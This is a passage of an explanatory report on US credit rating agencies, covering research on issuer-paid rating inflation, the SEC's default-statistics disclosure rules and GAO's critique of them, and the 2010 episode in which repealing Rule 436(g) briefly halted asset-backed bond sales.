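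Mathis and colleagues recommend a "platform-pays" model, in which issuers pay a central body, such as an exchange, that chooses the rating agency. Congress took up a similar idea in Section 939F of Dodd-Frank.

In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro argue that ratings get worse when fees are high, defaults are rare and agencies have to compete harder for analysts. If investment banks hire away the best analysts during a boom, ratings can get worse even if the remaining analysts are honest.

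### Adjustments outside the CDO model

The most direct test for bias is to compare an agency's ratings with the results of its own model. Griffin and Tang did this for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three large agencies. For each CDO, they compared the share the agency's model would allow to be AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA.

They first checked that the model was conventional by building a simple simulation of their own, whose results had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's. But the model's AAA shares had a correlation of only 0.49 with the actual AAA shares.

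In 84% of cases the agency rated a larger share AAA than its model allowed, and the average difference was 12.1 percentage points of the whole deal. The difference was largest where the model was strictest:

| CDOs, grouped by the model's result | AAA share under the model | Average adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest fifth | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Most generous fifth | About 85% | About zero | 85.3% |

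Analysts can adjust a model's results for honest reasons as well as to favour a client. They may know things the model leaves out, or they may think its extreme results are often wrong and move them towards the average. But analysts who consistently moved results towards the average would also lower the most generous ones, and on average these didn't change. Griffin and Tang also found that the legitimate reasons they checked, including the manager's experience, insurance and extra collateral, didn't explain the adjustments.

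The adjustments also made the ratings less accurate. CDOs with larger adjustments suffered more downgrades by the end of July 2009, so the analysts discarded useful information when they overrode the model. Griffin and Tang report, in the version of the study published in 2012, that the adjustments led to increasingly large AAA tranches.

Griffin and Tang also found that only 1.4% of the AAA tranches in CDOs that closed between January 1997 and March 2007 met the agency's published AAA default standard. About nine in ten met only its AA standard. Most new CDOs began to comply around 1 April 2007. Applying the looser standard looks more like a long-standing house practice than a favour to particular clients, and it increased the AAA share by only 2.7 percentage points.

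Griffin and Tang estimate that the tranches the agency rated AAA would have received BBB on average if it had followed both its model and its standards. They put the overvaluation at about $94 million per CDO, or $86 billion in total, based on the difference in yields between the two grades.

This is strong evidence against the view that the agency simply trusted a bad model. It is weaker evidence about the motive, because every bank in the sample was a paying client. Analysts might have made the same adjustments for investors who wanted more AAA bonds, or because they believed all CDOs should look roughly alike.

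### Large issuers, the 1974 switch and Fitch

To link inflated ratings to payment by issuers, researchers need a case where the conflict was stronger for some bonds than for others. In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012), Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan compared mortgage securities from large issuers with similar ones from small issuers, assuming that an agency would be more afraid of losing a large customer. In the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on the large issuers' securities, including the AAA ones. Those securities later fell further in price than the small issuers' securities.

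The higher yields suggest that investors partly saw through the ratings, which counts against any theory that assumes they took AAA at face value. Large issuers might also have differed in other ways, for instance by buying loans from lenders whose standards were slipping faster. If an agency failed to notice this, the same pattern would appear even if the agency wasn't favouring large issuers.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and Standard and Poor's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. For four years only Moody's charged issuers, until Standard and Poor's began doing so in July 1974. Before then, Standard and Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose until the difference disappeared.

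Comparing Standard and Poor's ratings with Moody's controls for anything that made bonds in general safer or riskier in those years. Standard and Poor's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, which lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year for the average issue. In the published version, Jiang and colleagues report that ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the agency or the issuer had more to gain.

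This is the cleanest evidence that payment by issuers raises ratings. But higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, because Standard and Poor's may have been too harsh before 1974, when it had less access to the companies it rated.

In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the effects of Fitch's growth from a minor agency into a serious rival. Fitch's market share grew at different speeds in different industries. Where it gained more market share, Moody's and Standard and Poor's gave higher corporate ratings, and these ratings were less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting default. This fits the prediction that competition for issuers lowers standards.

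However, Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. In 2015, Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence from Fitch's growth is therefore much weaker than the evidence from the 1974 switch.

### Evidence from inside the agencies

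Levin and Coburn's Senate subcommittee collected emails and testimony that bear directly on motive. In May 2004, a Standard and Poor's employee wrote that the agency had lost a large mortgage deal from the Japanese bank Mizuho to Moody's because it had demanded much more protection for investors. An email that August described a meeting about changing the criteria for CDOs because of the threat of losing deals. Richard Michalek, a former senior credit officer at Moody's, testified that banks had asked Moody's to keep him off their CDOs.

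Former Moody's employees told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the agency had put revenue and market share first after becoming a separate public company in 2000. Raymond McDaniel wrote in a confidential memo to Moody's directors in October 2007 that customers in some markets penalized quality by giving their business to whichever agency required the least protection for the highest rating. A House committee later published the memo.

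The agencies replied that a few emails proved nothing. Deven Sharma, the president of Standard and Poor's, told the House in October 2008 that SEC examiners found no evidence that the agency had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang partly agreed. The SEC's examination covered more than two million emails, and the evidence of misconduct was mostly limited to a few embarrassing ones, such as an analyst's remark that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

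The number of emails is a poor measure of the harm. The messages from 2004 were about the criteria for rating a whole class of bonds, and one change to those criteria could inflate hundreds of ratings without another incriminating email. The messages show that people at the agencies considered lost business when they discussed their methods, but not how much stricter the methods would have been otherwise.

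### The case for issuer-pays

An agency paid by the issuer may produce better ratings because the issuer tells it more. Bonsall (2014), in *The Impact of Issuer-Pay on Corporate Bond Rating Properties*, tested this using the same switches by Moody's and Standard and Poor's in the 1970s. When the issuer-paid agency was more optimistic about a company than the investor-paid agency, the company tended to be more profitable later. After an agency began charging issuers, it also became a more accurate and timely predictor of default relative to its investor-paid rival.

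Bonsall concludes that the higher ratings Jiang and colleagues found were better informed rather than inflated. Ratings rose mainly for weaker companies, which fits either explanation. These companies had the most to gain from pressuring the agency, but confidential information would also have been most useful for judging them.

Better information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, though, so it doesn't by itself explain why the average went up. Agencies may have been overcautious about companies they knew little about, or companies may have shared mostly good news. Ratings can also become both more informative and more generous. If an agency learns which of two B-rated companies is stronger, then raises that one by two grades and the other by one, it has ranked them more accurately but inflated both ratings.

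The decline in rating quality that Behr and colleagues found after mid-1975 doesn't contradict Bonsall, who compared the agencies with each other. Behr and colleagues blame regulation. Cole and Cooley do too in *Rating Agencies*, where they argue from theory that regulators' reliance on ratings distorted them more than the choice of who paid for them. They reason that information can be lost whether issuers or investors pay, because buyers of ratings don't have to reveal them, and that reputation would keep ratings sound if regulation didn't create an artificial demand for them.

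The conflict probably did less harm in corporate bonds than in mortgage securities. Moody's and Standard and Poor's generally rated large American corporate bonds whether or not the company asked, so a company had little to gain from shopping for a better rating. Thousands of companies issue bonds, so losing one would hardly affect an agency's revenue. In mortgage securities, a dozen or so banks arranged most of the deals, and each could take away many fees at once. A bank could also redesign a pool of loans in a few days to suit an agency's model, while a manufacturer can't rebuild its business to get a better rating.

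In *Credit Rating Agencies*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, Mandel (2020) defends payment by issuers more broadly. He argues that it gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, higher ratings went with lower default rates over ten years. But an agency can rank bonds correctly by risk and still rate them all too high.

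The investor-pays model has conflicts of its own. Investors who own a bond may dislike a downgrade because it lowers the bond's price and can force them to sell, while investors betting against the bond would welcome one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which clients' positions biased participants' ratings, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduced the bias.

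Some investors want inflated ratings. Under the capital rules, a generous rating could raise a bank's profits even if the bank knew the rating was wrong. If such banks had paid the agencies directly, they might have asked for inflated ratings too, as issuers did.

### Bias and the size of the mortgage losses

Standard and Poor's 1974 switch to payment by issuers raised its ratings by about a fifth of a category. Griffin and Tang estimate that AAA tranches of CDOs deserved BBB, three full categories lower, which is about fifteen times the 1974 increase. Payment by issuers on its own therefore doesn't normally cause inflation on the scale of the 2000s. The theories suggest that other conditions were also needed, including bonds complex enough to leave room for judgement, a few powerful customers, and a boom that made getting caught unlikely.

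Even without the adjustments, many CDOs would have failed. The hypothetical $300 million CDO from the previous section had a senior tranche of $225 million. If the agency had refused to add 12 points beyond its model, that tranche would have been $189 million, with more junior debt beneath it:

| Loss on each $100m pool | Loss on a senior tranche of $225m | Loss on a senior tranche of $189m |
|---|---|---|
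| $10m | 11% | None |
| $16m | 64% | 58% |
| $20m | 100% | 100% |

The smaller tranche would have survived a mild slump but done almost as badly as the larger one in a severe slump. Overriding the model turned some adequate ratings into bad ones, but the worst losses came from mistakes about housing and correlation already in the model.

Nobody can say how much of the agencies' error was honest, because all the large agencies charged issuers and no investor-paid agency of similar size rated the same mortgage securities. The available comparisons come from corporate bonds in the 1970s, or from mortgage issuers of different sizes, all of whom paid for their ratings. An investor-paid agency would probably have shared some of the optimism about house prices, as many investors did, but it would have had less to lose by asking what would happen if prices fell.

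## The default statistics that rating agencies must publish

In economic models of reputation, an agency stays honest only if customers notice its bad ratings and take their business elsewhere. Congress tried to make bad ratings easier to notice by requiring agencies to publish their track records. The SEC also hoped that small agencies with good records would win business from Moody's, Standard and Poor's and Fitch. Disclosure can work this way only if the agencies' figures are comparable and the people who choose agencies look at them.

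### The rules of 2007 and 2009

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 requires registered agencies to publish performance statistics over short, medium and long periods. SEC rules require each agency to include these statistics in Exhibit 1 of its registration form, Form NRSRO, and update them every year. At first the SEC required only transition and downgrade rates and didn't specify the length of the periods. From April 2009 it also required default rates and set the periods at one, three and ten years.

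A transition rate is the percentage of borrowers in one grade that moved to another grade, or kept the same one, over a period. In a hypothetical example from GAO, 91.3% of the borrowers rated A on 1 January are still rated A on 31 December, 1.3% have risen to AA and 6.9% have fallen to BBB. A transition matrix gives these percentages for every starting grade. A default rate is the percentage of borrowers in a grade that defaulted during the period.

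In 2007 the SEC asked whether it should prescribe a single method for calculating the figures. Some commenters replied that this was impractical because agencies define default differently, and that it might interfere with the agencies' rating methods. A few wanted a standard method so that users could compare agencies. The SEC left the choice to each agency and said it would keep considering the question.

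The SEC also wanted outsiders to be able to calculate their own statistics. *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2009) gave agencies until 10 August 2009 to publish the histories of a random 10% of their outstanding issuer-paid ratings in each class where they had at least 500 such ratings. A history lists every action on a rating, such as the first grade, an upgrade or a withdrawal, with its date. Later that year the SEC also required all registered agencies to publish complete histories for every rating they first issued on or after 26 June 2007.

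The best way to compare two agencies is to look at bonds that both have rated, and the 10% samples were almost useless for this. If two agencies each draw a random 10%, about ten of every 1,000 bonds they both rate will appear in both samples.

### Three default rates from the same bonds

Suppose an agency has rated 100 bonds B. Over the next three years 5 default, the agency withdraws its ratings on 35, and 60 are still rated at the end. Agencies usually withdraw a rating because the borrower has repaid the debt, but sometimes because they lack the information to keep rating the borrower.

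The simplest default rate is 5 out of 100, or 5%. An agency can instead leave out the withdrawn ratings, which gives 5 out of 65, or 7.7%. A third method allows for the fact that each bond could have defaulted, and been counted, until the agency withdrew its rating. It calculates the share of bonds that survive each year and multiplies the shares together:

```
          rated at start   default   withdrawn   share surviving
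Year 1         100            1          10       99/100 = 0.990
Year 2          89            2          12       87/89  = 0.978
Year 3          75            2          13       73/75  = 0.973

default rate = 1 − (0.990 × 0.978 × 0.973) = 5.8%
```

The three figures differ because they rest on different assumptions about the 35 bonds that the agency stopped rating. The 5% figure assumes none of them defaulted, which is right if the borrowers repaid. The other two assume these bonds would have defaulted about as often as the rest. If struggling companies are more likely to stop giving the agency information, both assumptions are too optimistic. Five defaults among the 35 would raise the true rate to 10%.

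The choice of method can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second agency rates 100 bonds B, 6 of them default, and it withdraws no ratings. Its default rate is 6% on any method, which is worse than the first agency's rate if the first reports 5%, but better if it reports 7.7%.

### What GAO found in 2010

GAO examined the statistics that the ten registered agencies published for 2009 and concluded that users could not compare them. Of the nine agencies registered to rate companies, no more than two calculated default rates in the same way, and GAO couldn't determine how one of the nine calculated its rates.

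Some agencies reported default rates for only the latest period, while others averaged over many years, in one case back to 1981. A long-run average covers booms and recessions, so it is the better guide when future conditions are unknown. A single period shows how ratings performed in that period's conditions. Both are reasonable, but an average that includes several recessions will usually be higher than the figure for one calm year, even if the two agencies' ratings are equally good.

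Two agencies measured defaults against each borrower's first rating, and one of them pooled all its first ratings from 1983 to 2009. Under that method, a company first rated AAA in 1983 that defaulted 25 years later counts as an AAA default, even if the agency had cut it to CCC long before. Four agencies published percentages without the number of ratings behind them, so a reader couldn't tell whether a 20% default rate was based on five borrowers or thousands.

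The rating histories were even less useful. GAO tried to calculate performance statistics from the 10% samples of seven agencies and couldn't get reliable results. None of the agencies published a guide to the variables in its file. One didn't count default as a rating, so its file contained no defaults. The samples also left out ratings that the agencies had withdrawn, so they would have missed any later defaults. One agency told GAO that about 20% of the defaults it reported for companies, financial institutions and insurers had happened after it withdrew the rating.

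The complete histories left out any company that an agency had first rated before 26 June 2007, including most large, established ones. GAO searched one agency's file for Ford, General Electric and the insurer Allstate and found none of them, although the agency was rating all three. Another agency said that newly rated companies were generally speculative grade. A researcher using these files would therefore have judged the agencies mainly on young, risky companies.

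GAO attributed much of this to the SEC, which had told the agencies what to publish but not how to calculate it. Congress had already passed the Dodd-Frank Act by the time GAO reported. Section 932 of the act requires the SEC to make the disclosures comparable between agencies and clear to investors with different levels of experience. The disclosures must also cover a range of years and include ratings that the agencies have withdrawn.

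### The present rules

The SEC proposed new rules in May 2011 and adopted them in August 2014. According to the SEC's *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014), the changes to Form NRSRO took effect on 1 January 2015 and the new rule on rating histories on 15 June 2015.

Exhibit 1 now has a fixed format. For each class of ratings, an agency publishes three matrices, covering the one, three and ten years up to the latest 31 December. Structured finance has separate tables for products such as residential mortgage securities, commercial mortgage securities and CDOs. For each matrix, the agency takes all the ratings outstanding on the start date and tracks only those to the end date.

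Each row of a matrix starts with a grade and the number of ratings in it, followed by the percentages that ended the period in each grade, defaulted, were paid off, or were withdrawn by the agency for other reasons. All of these are shares of the starting group, so the 100 bonds in the example above have a default rate of 5%. Readers can still calculate the 7.7% rate because withdrawals have their own column.

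Rule 17g-7 now requires each agency to publish its rating histories in XBRL, a format that labels each item so that computers can read it, and to update the file at least once a month (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). The file identifies each issuer and security and classifies each rating action. It also includes ratings outstanding three years before the rule took effect (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), so the histories reach back to June 2012 and should include companies like Ford.

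Agencies can wait up to 12 months to publish a rating action if the issuer paid for the rating, and up to 24 months for all other ratings, according to Egan-Jones' *Rule 17g-7 Rating Disclosure*. The SEC allowed the delay because agencies sell access to their ratings, and immediate publication would force an agency that relies on subscriptions to give away its product. The files are therefore too old to help investors decide what to buy today, but the delay matters much less to someone checking an agency's record over ten years.

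Few investors can use an XBRL file without converting it first. Marc Joffe and Frank Partnoy, a law professor, have tried to solve this by publishing the agencies' rating histories as ordinary spreadsheets.

The new rules dealt with most of GAO's complaints, but not all of them:

| Problem GAO found in 2010 | Present position |
|---|---|
| Agencies used different methods | One method, with withdrawn ratings kept in the starting group |
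| Some agencies gave percentages without totals | Every row shows the number of ratings |
| Histories left out companies first rated before June 2007 | Histories include ratings outstanding in June 2012 |
| Agencies defined default differently | Each agency still publishes its own definition |
| Agencies rated different kinds of borrower | Unchanged |

The last two problems are hard to solve because the SEC may not regulate the agencies' rating methods. They also limit what anyone can learn by comparing two agencies' matrices, even if both agencies filled them in the same way. An agency with a broad definition of default will report more defaults. In 2010 two of the registered agencies focused on Japanese borrowers and another rated only commercial mortgage securities, so differences between their figures and those of Moody's could have come from the borrowers rather than the ratings. Transition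 rates are also hard to compare, because some agencies try to disregard the economic cycle and change ratings slowly, while others respond quickly to news. The slower agency will look more stable whether or not it is more accurate.

The European Union's securities regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority, collects the agencies' data and publishes their default and transition statistics in a central repository. In the United States, each agency publishes its own tables, so readers have to find them and put them side by side.

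In June 2026 the SEC asked for comments, due by 7 August, on extending its approvals for the paperwork that Form NRSRO and its record-keeping rule, Rule 17g-2, require. The extensions don't change what agencies must publish. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Wants More Paperwork From Credit Raters* (2026), the SEC estimates that the form takes the industry about 2,300 hours a year and the records about 3,883 hours. That averages about 560 hours for each of the 11 agencies, or 14 weeks of one person's time. The total doesn't include the rating histories, and large agencies presumably spend far more than small ones. Still, disclosure on this scale costs little compared with the losses from bad ratings, so even a small improvement in accuracy would justify it.

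### Reading a real matrix

The tables in Egan-Jones' *2025 Form NRSRO Annual Certification* (2025) show what a reader gets from the new format. Egan-Jones is a small American agency that lived on subscriptions in 2010 and has since been in dispute with the SEC. Its one-year matrix for companies follows the 4,157 that had long-term ratings on 31 December 2023. Here are three of its rows, with the higher grades added together and the lower ones too:

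| Grade on 31 December 2023 | Companies | Higher grade a year later | Same grade | Lower grade or default | No longer rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A- | 248 | 0.4% | 81.4% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| BBB | 329 | 3.3% | 78.2% | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| BB+ | 212 | 7.1% | 59.0% | 22.6% | 11.3% |

The A- row covers 248 companies. A year later, 202 of them still had that grade, one had a higher grade and 25 had a lower one. Egan-Jones no longer rated the other 20.

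The BBB row looks much the same, except that 11 companies moved up. BBB is two steps above junk, so small downgrades matter more to investors in BBB companies than to investors in A- companies.

The row for BB+, the highest junk grade, is less reassuring. Egan-Jones cut the ratings of 48 of the 212 companies, more than a fifth, and raised only 15. Downgrades were also common in the next two grades down. Perhaps these companies' finances weakened in 2024, or perhaps Egan-Jones had rated them too generously in 2023. The matrix doesn't show which, but an investor could look up the same companies in other agencies' rating histories to see whether those agencies also downgraded them.

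Higher grades should also be more stable than lower ones, since a high grade is partly meant to indicate stability. But at Egan-Jones, about 71% of companies rated B+ kept their grade, compared with 57% of those rated BB, two steps higher.

Some rows contain too few companies to support any conclusion. Only two companies were rated AAA. The matrix for insurers covers 91 companies spread over 21 possible grades, and the AA- row has only one insurer. If that insurer had defaulted, the table would have shown a 100% default rate for AA-.

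Even a few hundred companies are a small sample when defaults are rare. Suppose an agency has 248 companies in a grade and none of them default in a year. If each has a 0.1% chance of default, the probability of a year without defaults is 78%. If each has a 0.3% chance, it is still 47%. One year without defaults is therefore weak evidence that the risk is 0.1% rather than 0.3%. An investor would need many years of data, and because defaults cluster in recessions, ten calm years provide less evidence than they appear to.

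Many companies also drop out of the longer matrices. Of the 60 companies that Egan-Jones rated B+ at the end of 2014, it had stopped rating 33 ten years later. In its three-year matrix for short-term ratings of companies, 238 had the lowest grade, C, at the end of 2021. By the end of 2024 it had stopped rating all but six of them (97.5%). An agency can have ordinary reasons for withdrawing ratings in bulk, but the six that remain are too few to judge the quality of the original 238.

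The standard method also gives agencies a reason to withdraw ratings from troubled companies. If an agency stops rating a company and doesn't track it afterward, a later default won't appear in the agency's figures, but the company still counts in the starting group, which lowers the default rate. Of the four agencies GAO asked about this in 2010, three tracked borrowers after withdrawing their ratings and one didn't.

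### Did better records win more business?

*The Performance Disclosures of Credit Rating Agencies* (Bai, 2010) tested whether issuers gave more work to agencies with better records. The disclosures the SEC required were too new to study directly, but Bloomberg had been selling much the same information since the 1990s, and nearly all the banks that advise issuers subscribed to it. Bai reasoned that if track records influenced issuers, the effect should already be visible.

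The study covers seven agencies' long-term ratings of industrial companies, financial institutions and insurers from 2000 to 2009. Bai scored each agency on four measures:

- the share of its ratings that ended in default
- the share of its investment-grade ratings that fell to junk
- how often it changed its ratings
- how often it changed them by three steps or more

Bai then compared these scores with the number of new issuer-paid ratings each agency won in the following year. Agencies with worse records tended to win more business from industrial companies and financial institutions. The correlation between an agency's default ratio and its new business was 0.51 for industrial companies, 0.47 for financial institutions, and close to zero for insurers.

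The large agencies had worse scores and more customers, so Bai also controlled for each agency's existing market share. Most of the performance measures then made no clear difference to new business. Existing share was a strong predictor: each extra percentage point over the previous three years went with another 0.85 points in the current year. The same was true in 2007–2009, when the failure of ratings was widely known in the bond market, although Bai had only 48 observations for those years. Bai concluded that issuers chose agencies by name and habit.

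Bai's default ratio is a poor measure of accuracy, though, because it counts defaults in all grades together. Suppose two agencies each rate 1,000 companies, and their BBB and B companies default at Standard and Poor's long-run averages of 0.28% and 7.28% a year. Neither agency makes any mistakes:

| | BBB companies | B companies | Expected default ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency with safer customers | 900 | 100 | 1.0% |
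| Agency with riskier customers | 100 | 900 | 6.6% |

The second agency looks more than six times worse only because it rated riskier companies. Moody's and Standard and Poor's give many American companies junk ratings, which could explain much of their poor score. The share of investment-grade ratings that fell to junk is a fairer measure because it excludes companies already rated junk. For industrial companies, it averaged about 7% a year at each of the three large agencies and 3% at DBRS, a Canadian agency with about 3% of the market. This is some evidence that a better record didn't attract customers.

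Bai's strongest evidence is that market shares hardly changed between the three years before the 2006 Act and the three years after it. That would be surprising if issuers or investors were punishing agencies for bad ratings. But the data end in 2009, before the SEC required a standard matrix, so the study can't show whether clearer figures would have had more effect.

Bai thought the format of the disclosures was part of the problem. People can consider only four or five pieces of information at once, so they rely on a brand name when a comparison is difficult. Moody's 10% sample alone had 463,061 rows. The agencies also sorted borrowers differently. Standard and Poor's listed the insurance group Unum as an insurer, while A.M. Best, which specializes in insurance, listed it as a corporate issuer. An issuer that wanted to hire a little-known agency with a good record had no simple ranking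 to show its investors.

The standard matrices have removed some of this difficulty, but they don't give issuers a reason to care. An issuer wants the highest rating that investors will believe, and the most accurate agency may not provide it. Investors have more reason to read the figures, but they don't choose the agency. They can still demand higher yields on bonds whose ratings they distrust, as they did with large issuers' mortgage securities in 2004–2006. If they also demanded higher yields on bonds rated by agencies with poor records, issuers would have a reason to avoid those agencies.

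In 2010, Senator Al Franken proposed that a board use the records to assign rating jobs to agencies by performance, rather than letting issuers choose. Congress dropped the idea from the final Dodd-Frank bill and instead ordered the study in Section 939F, which SEC staff delivered in December 2012. Under Franken's proposal, the statistics would have affected which agencies got work, but agencies would also have had more reason to manipulate them, for example by withdrawing ratings before companies defaulted.

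The SEC may also suspend or revoke an agency's registration for one class of securities if the agency lacks the resources to produce sound ratings consistently. In deciding this, the SEC must consider whether the agency's ratings in that class have been inaccurate over a sustained period. Published default rates are an obvious source of evidence, because SEC examiners aren't allowed to judge the substance of ratings. But such a sanction would come only after years of bad ratings, when investors had already lost money.

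### Products without a track record

Buyers of mortgage CDOs in 2006 would have learned little even from perfect statistics. A ten-year matrix published in early 2007 would have followed bonds rated by the end of 1996, when the market for subprime mortgage securities was still small. A one-year matrix would have followed bonds only through 2006, before the mass downgrades began in July 2007. The AAA grade's reputation came largely from companies, whose AAA ratings had a nearly spotless record, and CDOs received the same grade without such a record of their own.

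By 2006 the agencies could have pointed to thousands of mortgage securities that were paying on time, but all of them depended on the same housing market. If the optimist from the earlier example gives a slump a 0.1% chance each year and the pessimist gives it 10%, the probability of five years without a slump is 99.5% on the optimist's view and 59% on the pessimist's. Someone who began equally confident in both would be only 63% confident in the optimist after five good years, however many bonds had paid in full.

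A default rate for a broad class of ratings can also hide a product that defaults often. GAO pointed out in 2010 that the agencies reported asset-backed securities as a single class, which mixed mortgages with car loans, student loans and credit card debt. Suppose a class contains 2,000 bonds backed by car loans, none of which default, and 100 CDOs, of which 28 do. The default rate is 28% for the CDOs but 1.3% for the class, so the class figure wouldn't alarm many CDO buyers.

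Separate tables for each product are therefore an improvement, even for new products. If a product's ten-year table starts with only a handful of bonds, buyers can see that its AAA rating rests on a model and not on experience. This only works if the SEC keeps dividing the classes finely enough, and it can't create a class for a product until it knows the product is different. In the early 2000s, a regulator could easily have put mortgage CDOs in the same class as CDOs built from corporate debt, which had a longer history.

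For a new product, information about how the agency reached the rating is more useful than default rates. Under the SEC's 2009 rules, as Bai describes them, an agency must record its reasons when a model is a substantial part of the rating process and the final rating of a structured bond differs materially from the model's result. Griffin and Tang found such differences in most of the CDOs they studied, but they needed an agency's internal data to see them. Agencies keep these records for SEC examiners, so investors still can't see when an agency has overridden its model.

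Under the other rule, an agency that an issuer hires to rate a structured bond must give other registered agencies access to information about the deal, so that they can publish their own ratings. An agency that the issuer didn't hire has no fee from the issuer to lose and can say that the hired agency's rating is too high before any defaults occur. But nobody pays it for the work unless investors subscribe.

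## The 2010 attempt to make agencies liable for ratings in bond prospectuses

Default statistics become available years after a rating, and nobody has to act on them. Liability can give an agency a reason to check a rating before publishing it, because the agency may have to compensate investors. Section 939G of Dodd-Frank exposed rating agencies to the kind of lawsuit that auditors face when their reports appear in a prospectus. It took effect on 22 July 2010, but the SEC's staff suspended the disclosure requirement on which it depended the same day.

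### Expert liability under Section 11

Before selling bonds to the public, an issuer must file a registration statement with the SEC that includes the prospectus investors receive. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if the registration statement misstates or omits a material fact. They can sue the issuer, its directors and the banks that sell the bonds. They can also sue an accountant, engineer, appraiser or other expert who prepared or certified part of the statement, but only if the expert consented in writing to be named in it.

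The issuer is liable no matter how careful it was. An expert can avoid liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what it wrote. This is a negligence standard with the burden of proof reversed, since investors don't have to show that the expert was careless. In a 2011 letter to the SEC, *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB*, Massachusetts attorney general Martha Coakley quoted a 1933 congressional report that called this "a duty of competence as well as innocence".

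Damages are roughly the fall in the bond's price. An investor who paid $100 for a bond that is worth $60 at the time of the suit can claim up to $40, less any part of the fall that the defendant can show had another cause, such as higher interest rates.

Liability on this scale could change an agency's incentives in a boom. In the earlier illustration, inflating the rating was profitable because a 0.2% chance of a scandal had an expected cost of $400,000, less than the agency's $1 million fee. If the agency also owed investors $500 million after a scandal, the expected cost would rise to $1.4 million, and inflating the rating would no longer be profitable.

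From 1982 to 2010, the SEC's Rule 436(g) protected NRSROs from this risk. Under the rule, an NRSRO's rating didn't count as a part of the registration statement prepared by an expert, so issuers could print it without the agency's consent. Agencies without NRSRO status were not exempt, but they rated very little debt.

In October 2009 the SEC asked for comments on ending the exemption and published 11 replies. Five came from employees and consultants of the four major agencies (Moody's, Standard and Poor's, Fitch and DBRS), all of whom opposed the change. Michel Madelain, Moody's chief operating officer, warned that agencies would rate fewer issuers, especially small ones. Laurence Tribe and Thomas Goldstein, legal consultants to Moody's, saw a substantial risk that agencies couldn't produce ratings at all if they had to prove in court that they had taken care. The supporters included CalPERS,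 the pension fund for California's public employees, and the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members managed more than $3 trillion.

Congress acted before the SEC did, declaring in the single sentence of section 939G that Rule 436(g) "shall have no force or effect". The section had no transition period, so it took effect one day after the president signed the act.

### July 2010

The repeal conflicted with Regulation AB, the SEC's disclosure rules for asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans such as mortgages or car loans. If the sale of such a bond depends on a certain rating, as it usually does, the prospectus must state the minimum rating and name the agency. After the repeal, an issuer needed the agency's written consent to do this, and an agency that consented accepted liability under Section 11.

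The agencies would continue to rate bonds, but they wouldn't let issuers put the ratings in registration statements until they understood the liability, according to *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Moody's announced this position on 15 July, Standard and Poor's on 16 July and DBRS on 20 July. Fitch did the same.

President Obama signed the act on Wednesday 21 July. Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, was about to sell $1.08 billion of bonds backed by car loans. The sale stalled that day, along with one planned by another issuer, according to Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Gives Six-Month Reprieve To Rating Agencies*. (Morgan Lewis dates the problem to the following day.)

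The repeal took effect on Thursday 22 July, and public sales of asset-backed securities stopped. Ford wrote to the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, asking its staff not to recommend enforcement if Ford left the ratings out of its prospectus. Meredith Cross, the division's director, had already announced that relief would come within a day. Romanek's *Dodd-Frank* (2010), a post on a securities lawyers' blog, reproduces her statement. The staff issued its letter that Thursday. Ford had asked only about its own bonds, but the relief covered every issuer of asset-backed securities for sales that began before 24 January 2011.

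Fitch published a fuller defence of its refusal on 23 July. It argued that the law had not treated agencies as experts because ratings contain predictions that "by their nature cannot be verified as facts". Ford sold its bonds before the end of July.

Four months later the agencies were still refusing. In a second letter to Ford, dated 23 November, SEC staff (2010) extended the relief "pending further notice". The staff explained that without it, issuers could not keep selling asset-backed securities through registered offerings, which give investors more protection than private sales do. The staff also wanted time to finish the other rules that Dodd-Frank required.

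Both documents were no-action letters, in which SEC staff say they won't recommend enforcement. Such a letter doesn't change the law, bind the SEC's commissioners or stop investors from suing. Regulation AB still required the rating, so Coakley warned in March 2011 that issuers who left it out might be liable for the omission. Several issuers had told their shareholders that the SEC had "permitted" the omission or "relieved" them of the requirement.

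### Why corporate bonds went on selling

No SEC rule required an ordinary company to put its bond rating in the prospectus. Many companies had done so by choice, and after 22 July they could simply leave it out. SEC staff guidance issued that day, as Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Issues Guidance on Use of Credit Ratings in Securities Offerings* (2010) summarizes it, also let issuers tell investors the rating in other ways:

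| Where the rating appears | Does the agency have to consent? |
|---|---|
| Prospectus or registration statement, as a description of the bonds | Yes |
| Registration statement, to explain a rating change or how ratings affect the company's cash, borrowing costs or contracts | No |
| Term sheet, press release or "free writing prospectus" (a separate sales document) | No, unless the issuer also files it as a formal prospectus |

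Investors in asset-backed securities also still see ratings. Ford Credit's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2025), for a sale of about $1.3 billion of bonds backed by car leases, lists AAA from Fitch and Aaa from Moody's beside the main classes. The rating helps sell the bond as it did before 2010, but it appears outside the document for which the agency would be liable as an expert.

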